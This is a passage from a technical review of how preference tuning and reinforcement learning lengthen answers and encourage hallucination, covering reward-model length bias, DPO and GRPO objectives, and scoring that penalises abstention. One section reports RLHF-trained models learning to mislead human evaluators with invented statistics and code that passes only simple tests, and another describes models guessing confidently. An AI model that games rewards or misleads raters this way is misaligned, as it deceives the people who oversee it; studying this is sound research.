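Balancing the WebGPT data so that long and short answers won equally often removed the link between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level of guessing. Much of the original accuracy therefore probably came from length, although the smaller size of the balanced set may also have contributed to the drop. On RLCD, balancing barely weakened the link, so it doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model.

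Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking the difference between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, whether or not it was the preferred answer. The reward models seem to have learned to favor length from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and to have applied the same rule elsewhere.

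A small amount of data can also create a bias towards formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of the same kind, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted answer half the time. With no added pairs, the model chose the answer with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

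These experiments tested formatting, and a length bias may be harder to implant. In the added pairs, the responses differed only in formatting, and the formatted one always won. In ordinary comparisons, length varies along with everything else, and the longer response often loses. Still, the results show that a developer can't dismiss a bias just because few examples contain it. Testing the reward model on pairs that differ in one feature is more reliable than counting examples.

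### Length bias in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The exception was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

They used school mathematics problems because a solution can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B produced a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

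All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct solution when it was verbose, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, sometimes giving a wrong solution a higher score because the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The test covers only one kind of question. A small model wrote the longer solutions, so a few of the lower scores may have been deserved.

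They then removed length from the reward models' internal calculations. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which the reward model converts into a score. The researchers averaged these numbers over the verbose solutions and over the concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the "length direction", p, scaled to have length 1. For each new answer with numbers h, they subtracted the part that lies along that direction:

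h_new = h − (p · h) p

The score then depends only on what is left. This substantially reduced the DeBERTa model's preference for verbosity and the newer models' penalty on it. Accuracy on concise solutions held up, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly. The success of such a simple change suggests that these models represent length fairly separately from correctness. The same method did not work well on sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with the user.

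### What reinforcement learning does with the reward

Singhal and colleagues also traced the bias into the tuned model. They trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. The training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model's probabilities.

One study measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. For example, if the reward rises by 1.0 overall but by only 0.2 among answers of similar length, the shift towards longer answers accounts for 80% of the gain.

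| Dataset | Length before | Length after | Share of reward gain explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 98% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 73% |

The figures for WebGPT and Stack are based on few answers, because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, the shares were 85%, 44% and 81%. Length may matter less on Stack partly because its answers started close to the token limit and had little room to grow.

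In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. LLM judges that simulate human raters then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

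| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no penalty for moving away | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that ignored content did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, so a higher win rate after preference tuning is weak evidence that the reward model measures answer quality.

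The length-only result doesn't show that the judges simply chose whatever was longer. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers were just 18 tokens longer than the starting model's, yet they won more often than the longest of eight ordinary answers. On RLCD, dropping the penalty made answers much longer and removed nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive text. These are the preferences of LLM judges, which may have a length bias of their own.

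### Why DPO can lengthen answers without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still lengthened answers on all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues tested. Answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

The reinforcement learning step in RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

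where x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_ref is the model before tuning. KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best possible π has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

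Both answers to a prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, in which y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The model now acts as its own reward model. Its "implicit reward" for an answer is β times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

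implicit reward = β Σ log [π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

A small gain on each token therefore adds up to more in a longer answer. Suppose, unrealistically, that the untuned model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at every position, and tuning halves this to 0.5%. Each token that continues the answer becomes slightly more probable and gains about 0.005 in log probability. A preferred answer of 200 tokens then gains about 0.5 more than a rejected one of 100. (The end token becomes less probable in both answers, and this cancels.)

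With β at 0.1, the margin between the two answers grows by 0.05 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. The loss would have risen to 0.719 if the shorter answer had been preferred. But if the longer answer is preferred in 60% of such pairs, the average loss still falls, to 0.688. The model's average answer has doubled from 100 tokens to 200, even though the model has learned nothing about which answers are better.

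*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a formal proof that DPO is sensitive to length. The size of the effect depends on the data and has to be measured.

### How far the lengths move

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged only 5% longer than rejected ones in the first set and 8% longer in the second, but after DPO the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, produced longer answers.

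Most of this growth in length came early in training. On the conversations, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate judged by GPT-4 peaked at that point. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best win rate could therefore choose a model that differs from the starting model mainly in writing longer answers.

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the training data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the model's own new answers. They conclude that the bias emerges when the model's answers go beyond the lengths in its training data.

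That conclusion may be right, but part of the second result follows from the definition of the implicit reward. A tuned model usually gives its own answers a higher probability than the untuned model does, so the reward, which is a sum over tokens, tends to grow with length even if the comparisons had no length bias. The increase in answer length is stronger evidence for the conclusion.

Their correction, R-DPO, subtracts α for every token in an answer from the reward that the model is trying to maximise. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, instead replace the sum with an average per token. If n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers, the three methods put different margins inside −log σ( ):

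- DPO: β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]
- R-DPO: the DPO margin + α(n_w − n_l)
- SimPO: (β / n_w) log π(y_w | x) − (β / n_l) log π(y_l | x) − γ

R-DPO's extra term raises the margin when the preferred answer is longer and lowers it when the preferred answer is shorter, so the model learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. With α at 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5. The strength of the training signal is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.38 for this pair and 0.62 for a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter.

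In Park and colleagues' test, R-DPO's answers were a little longer than the starting model's, but much closer to them in length than ordinary DPO's were. On the conversations, R-DPO's win rate rose throughout training and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers almost half as long. This suggests that much of the length ordinary DPO added was unnecessary.

SimPO has to average log probability over tokens because it drops the comparison with the untuned model. The log probability of a whole answer falls with every token. At −1 per token, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 200-token answer scores −200. Without the average, the model would have to inflate the probability of long text to rank a longer preferred answer first. Dividing by length gives both answers −1. The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer has to outscore the other. When Meng and colleagues removed the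 division, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

Averaging doesn't guarantee stable length, since Gemma 2 9B's AlpacaEval answers grew by 17% after SimPO. DPO doesn't always lengthen answers, either. Meng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each prompt, and used a small model to pick the best and worst for training. Llama's AlpacaEval answers became 3% shorter after DPO on these pairs and 4% shorter after SimPO.

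### Errors that raters miss

Length is one of several features that can win a comparison without making an answer more accurate. Another is a confident tone.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less, so training a model on such ratings rewards accuracy fairly weakly.

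In a second experiment, five models received hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
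| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had the highest error rate in the researchers' check and the lowest in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, even though they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. There were only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' results is much too large to be. Cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

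More assertive texts also received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that RLHF may teach models to sound more assertive. At the same rating, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores without RLHF. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

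Reward models can also penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers, and all five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the phrase. Adding it to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Tuning with such rewards may therefore train a model to state its guesses as facts.

### When tuning makes wrong answers more convincing

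*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at spotting a model's errors after RLHF.

In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

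People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

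| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed after RLHF, but people approved about two-thirds of their wrong answers to reading questions, up from fewer than half before. People tried at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

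Before RLHF, the model's wrong arguments were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, the model made up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a reader cited them as the reason for agreeing. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests people wrote.

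Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewards that reflected the raters' weaknesses, rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

The size of the effect depends partly on the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and take roughly 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three minutes. The models were also small and are now old. But raters who produce training data often work quickly too. A developer can repeat this test on a current model by having people judge answers from the checkpoints before and after preference tuning.

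### When a longer answer is better

Preference tuning can lengthen answers for good reasons. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers can be more informative, and Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. If raters choose a fuller answer because it includes a necessary step, the reward model should score it higher. A model whose answers were too short before tuning should write longer ones afterwards.

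Preference tuning also doesn't lengthen answers when the raters' goal doesn't favour length. Harmlessness is one such goal, because a short refusal is usually harmless even if it isn't helpful. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to judge whether replies were harmless. Its scores fell slightly as replies grew longer, with a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO with this reward did not increase length.

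One of their WebGPT examples shows that a longer answer can be better in one way and worse in another. The question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a paragraph explaining that the magnetic force between the two metals makes them separate. In fact, the magnet attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. A rater who looked only at the chosen option would be right to prefer the second answer, but would also reward the false explanation.

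Results on Stack suggest that at least some of the learned length was unnecessary. PPO with a reward model trained on balanced data produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for ordinary PPO, and LLM judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and judges preferred the shorter answers just 44% of the time. Whether to remove a preference for length therefore depends on the data, and a developer can't decide this from the reward model's correlation with length.

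### The path from length bias to false claims

These findings suggest how length bias could lead to hallucination. Comparisons favour longer answers, tuning makes the model write more, and longer answers contain more false claims. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's longer answers had lower precision. But the evidence for these steps comes from different models and data. Singhal and Park and their colleagues measured length, reward and preference but did not check whether claims were true. Zhao and colleagues changed length through the prompt, which may not have the same effect as training. Wen and colleagues changed the reward and measured accuracy, but did not vary length separately.

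FLAME's standard preference tuning comes closer. By the midpoint calculation, about 6.7 of the 8.2 false claims it added to each biography came from the model making more claims. But tuning changed what the model wrote as well as how much, so a preference for length may not have been the cause.

A developer could test the whole path by tuning three copies of one checkpoint, one with the original reward model, one with a repaired version that has the length direction removed, and one with the length-only formula. An evaluator then counts and checks the claims in each copy's answers, at both natural and matched lengths. If the original reward model leads to more false claims than the repaired one only at natural length, the extra length is the likely cause. If the gap remains at matched lengths, the repair has probably removed something besides length, such as a preference for a confident tone.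 The third copy shows how much harm comes from rewarding length alone.

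## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers does to length and accuracy

When a program checks the final answer, a rater's preference for long or confident text no longer affects the reward. Responses can still become longer because of how the training algorithm spreads the reward over a response's tokens. Separately, they can become less truthful because the reward usually gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, which encourages guessing.

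### The GRPO objective

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this training, and DeepSeek used it for its early reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, and a program gives each a reward R, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

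Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training adjusts the model to raise this objective:

J = average over questions of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t in that response divided by its old probability. The clip function limits that ratio to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in one update. Some versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as RLHF does.

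Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If four of eight responses are right, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so right responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formulas. When k of G responses are right, the advantage is √((G − k)/k) for right responses and −√(k/(G − k)) for wrong ones.

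### What dividing by length does

The factor 1/|oᵢ| spreads each response's advantage evenly over its tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the response has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Among right responses with equal advantages, the factor favors short ones, because each token of a 100-token response receives ten times as much reinforcement as each token of a 1,000-token response.

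*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a length bias. Its corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so a token carries the same weight in a short response as in a long one. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

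Implementations of PPO, the older algorithm common in RLHF, can have the same problem as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that the code did in all five open-source projects they examined. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length.

### How much of the growth is useful reasoning

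DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work. Liu and colleagues found that its base model wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" on mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its self-checking responses were not necessarily more accurate.

When trained on competition mathematics, the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave longer responses as its reward rose, whether it was trained with GRPO or Dr. GRPO. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO reasoned about as well as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong responses were much shorter.

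Some of the early growth probably reflects useful reasoning, since it accompanied better results and remained after the correction. Much of the later growth seems to come from the loss function. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much each cause explains. Because Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Fatemi and colleagues agree that wrong answers drive length up, but they dispute this explanation. They point out that a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so dividing by length doesn't simply make its loss smaller. That is true of the total loss, but training depends on how much the loss changes with each token's probability, and that amount does shrink as the response gets longer.

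Their own explanation for GRPO is that when a response is wrong, training can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of the end token, which makes the model more likely to continue. This alone doesn't determine the overall effect on length, because the same penalty also lowers the probability of all the earlier tokens, which kept the response going.

For PPO they derive a more direct link. PPO commonly gives tokens less credit the further they are from the end, by a factor λ per token. If R is the final reward minus the value that the algorithm had predicted for it, and T is the number of tokens, the average loss is roughly proportional to:

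−R / (T × (1 − λ))

With λ at 0.95 and R at −0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.1 for a 100-token response and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one, so longer failures have a smaller loss. T appears in the formula because the loss is averaged over the response, which is the step Liu and colleagues criticise. The two papers therefore agree more about PPO than their dispute over GRPO suggests.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the prediction with four olympiad problems that a small reasoning model never solved. Every response earned the same negative reward, yet PPO made the responses longer. This is good evidence that length can grow without any successful reasoning to reinforce. With GRPO, responses to four such problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every response in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model remains.

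Fatemi and colleagues found that training shortened responses when the model could sometimes solve the problems. They used three sets of four problems each, with average success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. On each set, with either algorithm, accuracy rose as length fell. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar effect of difficulty in models that read images, where training on a hard set of questions lengthens responses until the model can solve most of them.

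Fatemi and colleagues took two small models that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained them further with PPO on only eight problems, to see how much of the reasoning was unnecessary. The table shows accuracy and average response length before and after this training.

| Test | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
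| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six mathematics comparisons, though some of these falls could be due to chance, as AIME has only 30 problems and AMC 40. The paper says that accuracy held up, but average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Much of the reasoning was unnecessary on these tests, but removing it may have slightly reduced accuracy.

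The same paper reports that wrong responses are much longer than right ones. On MATH-500, the 7B model's wrong responses averaged 10,436 tokens, compared with 3,204 for its right ones. As with verbosity compensation, hard problems could explain both the length and the errors.

Other researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters in ordinary GRPO training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect is small because right and wrong responses contribute about equally. The positive and negative advantages within a group do add up to zero, but the length of wrong responses can still change on its own. In *R²PO* (2026), correct answers to school mathematics problems stayed at 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. That increase is only 5%, and it was measured early in training on 100 problems. In *RL in Name Only?*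 (2025), models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than models trained only on right ones, which also suggests that wrong responses are a source of the added length.

A developer can check for this bias by plotting the lengths of right and wrong responses separately against the reward. If wrong responses keep growing after the reward levels off, the next step is to repeat the run, changing only |oᵢ| to a constant.

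### Whether the visible answer grows too

Reasoning can get longer without the visible answer getting longer. Liu et al. and Fatemi et al. count the whole response, so their results don't show how much of the growth was in the visible answer. In GRPO, |oᵢ| is also the length of the reasoning and visible answer together. If a response has 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 50 of visible answer, the length term applies almost entirely to reasoning tokens. The reward program checks only the final answer, so an explanation around it doesn't change the reward.

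The evidence from finished models is mixed. Switching reasoning on barely changed the visible answers of most models in YapBench, while Mistral's small chat models began showing their working in the visible answer after fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would provide better evidence, as long as the evaluator counts reasoning and visible text separately and includes ordinary questions as well as mathematics.

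### Why a model might guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination first to pretraining, which they argue would produce false statements even if all the training text were true. Their proof turns a base model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and it has to sort a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The model's own rate of false statements then satisfies, approximately:

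error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate)

The exact version subtracts two terms. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to produce this calibration.

A model can learn the patterns in spelling, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the model has no information about a set of them, the classifier will be wrong about half the time, and nearly all the birthdays the model states will be wrong. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear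 only once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong.

Later training can teach a model to abstain, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages abstaining. When a right answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

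Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error and state this rule in the prompt. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points by the formula, although the 2025 preprint says two. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain, which scores zero. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. Without the penalty, it should answer in both cases.

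The same incentive can enter training directly when the reward uses the same scoring. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question under GRPO, of which one is a lucky guess, three are wrong guesses and four say "I don't know". The lucky guess has an advantage of 2.65, and each of the other seven attempts has −0.38. The advantages sum to +1.5 for the four guesses and −1.5 for the four abstentions. If no guess succeeds, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't encourage guessing. The incentive to guess should therefore be stronger on multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed, than on questions about birthdays.

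Some rewards favour guessing even more. In Fatemi and colleagues' PPO experiments, a correct boxed answer earned +1, an incorrect one −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer −1. An "I don't know" without a boxed answer would therefore have scored worse than a random number in a box. This scheme makes sense for training on problems that always have an answer, but the habit of guessing could carry over to factual questions.

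### Two small models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that counts abstentions separately. The last three columns show points per 100 questions under different error penalties, calculated from answers the models gave without being told of any penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
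|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Subtracting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the other model ahead. With a penalty of one point or more, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

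Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the argument in *Nature*, add an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than a single answer for all four models at every penalty tested, from zero to nine. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

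### Objections to the guessing argument

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but neither the proof nor the SimpleQA comparison measures how strong this effect is. The link is more direct when reinforcement learning uses the same scoring as its reward.

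The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini isn't a controlled test either, because the models differ in more than their incentives. Both reason before they answer, so the comparison shows that a reasoning model can abstain often, but it doesn't show which part of the model's training made it do so. An older result also counts against a simple link between reasoning training and guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may have helped the o1 models recognise what they didn't know.

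Telling a model the penalty for errors may not be enough. In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that the four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points. They were overconfident even though they had been told the rule, so scoring can't be the only problem. A model also needs a reasonable estimate of whether its answer is right.

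Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores how serious an error is and how much doubt the answer expresses. They note that their framework counts a biography with one false claim the same as one with ten. Rewarding abstention on short questions may therefore not stop a model from padding a long answer with doubtful details.

### o1, o3 and o4-mini

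OpenAI's April 2025 results drew attention to hallucination in reasoning models. On PersonQA, the hallucination rate roughly doubled from o1 to o3 and was higher still for the smaller o4-mini, at 48%. o4-mini was also the least accurate of the three, at 36%.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall. If both rates are shares of all questions, the additional claims account for only about half of o3's extra errors. On the same assumption, 57% of o4-mini's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 36% of o3's and 25% of o1's.

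The comparison is also hard to generalise. OpenAI noted that the effect appeared minor on SimpleQA. Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the figures justified headlines saying that o3 and o4-mini hallucinate far more than earlier models.

The next generation of models did better on some tests. In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the source of the SimpleQA figures above, GPT-5-thinking-mini had an error rate of 26%, about a third of o4-mini's. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning. But on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting still answered about half the questions wrongly. Error rates therefore didn't rise steadily after o3, but the models still guess.

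### Factual accuracy before and after training

Comparing different products can't show what reinforcement learning did to any of them. Studies that compare training methods come closer, but their results conflict. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models trained to reason with only supervised fine-tuning, or only reinforcement learning, could make more factual errors than models without reasoning training. Using both worked better. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that large models made more false statements in their reasoning after training that rewarded only the outcome. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), that increase often occurred even after supervised fine-tuning, and the question remains open.

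The type of task may explain some of the conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models do better on complex problems but can hallucinate more on simple questions that need little reasoning. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found this kind of loss in all eight of the image-reading reasoning models it tested. Each hallucinated more than the model it was trained from on tests of what a picture shows. Those tests measure faithfulness to an image, so the models may not have lost any factual knowledge.

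Researchers have proposed several causes besides the incentive to guess. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward for the final answer gives almost no guidance on the steps before it, so training can reinforce a false step that happens to precede a right answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that developers train mainly on mathematics and code and often overlook factual accuracy. Both papers propose rewards with additional checks. A developer could test the second explanation more directly by training two copies of a checkpoint with the same reward rule, one on mathematics alone and one on a mixture that includes factual questions.

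*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on terms and entities that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. Longer reasoning at the time of use doesn't seem to explain the difference. Allowing a model to reason more did not raise its rate, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

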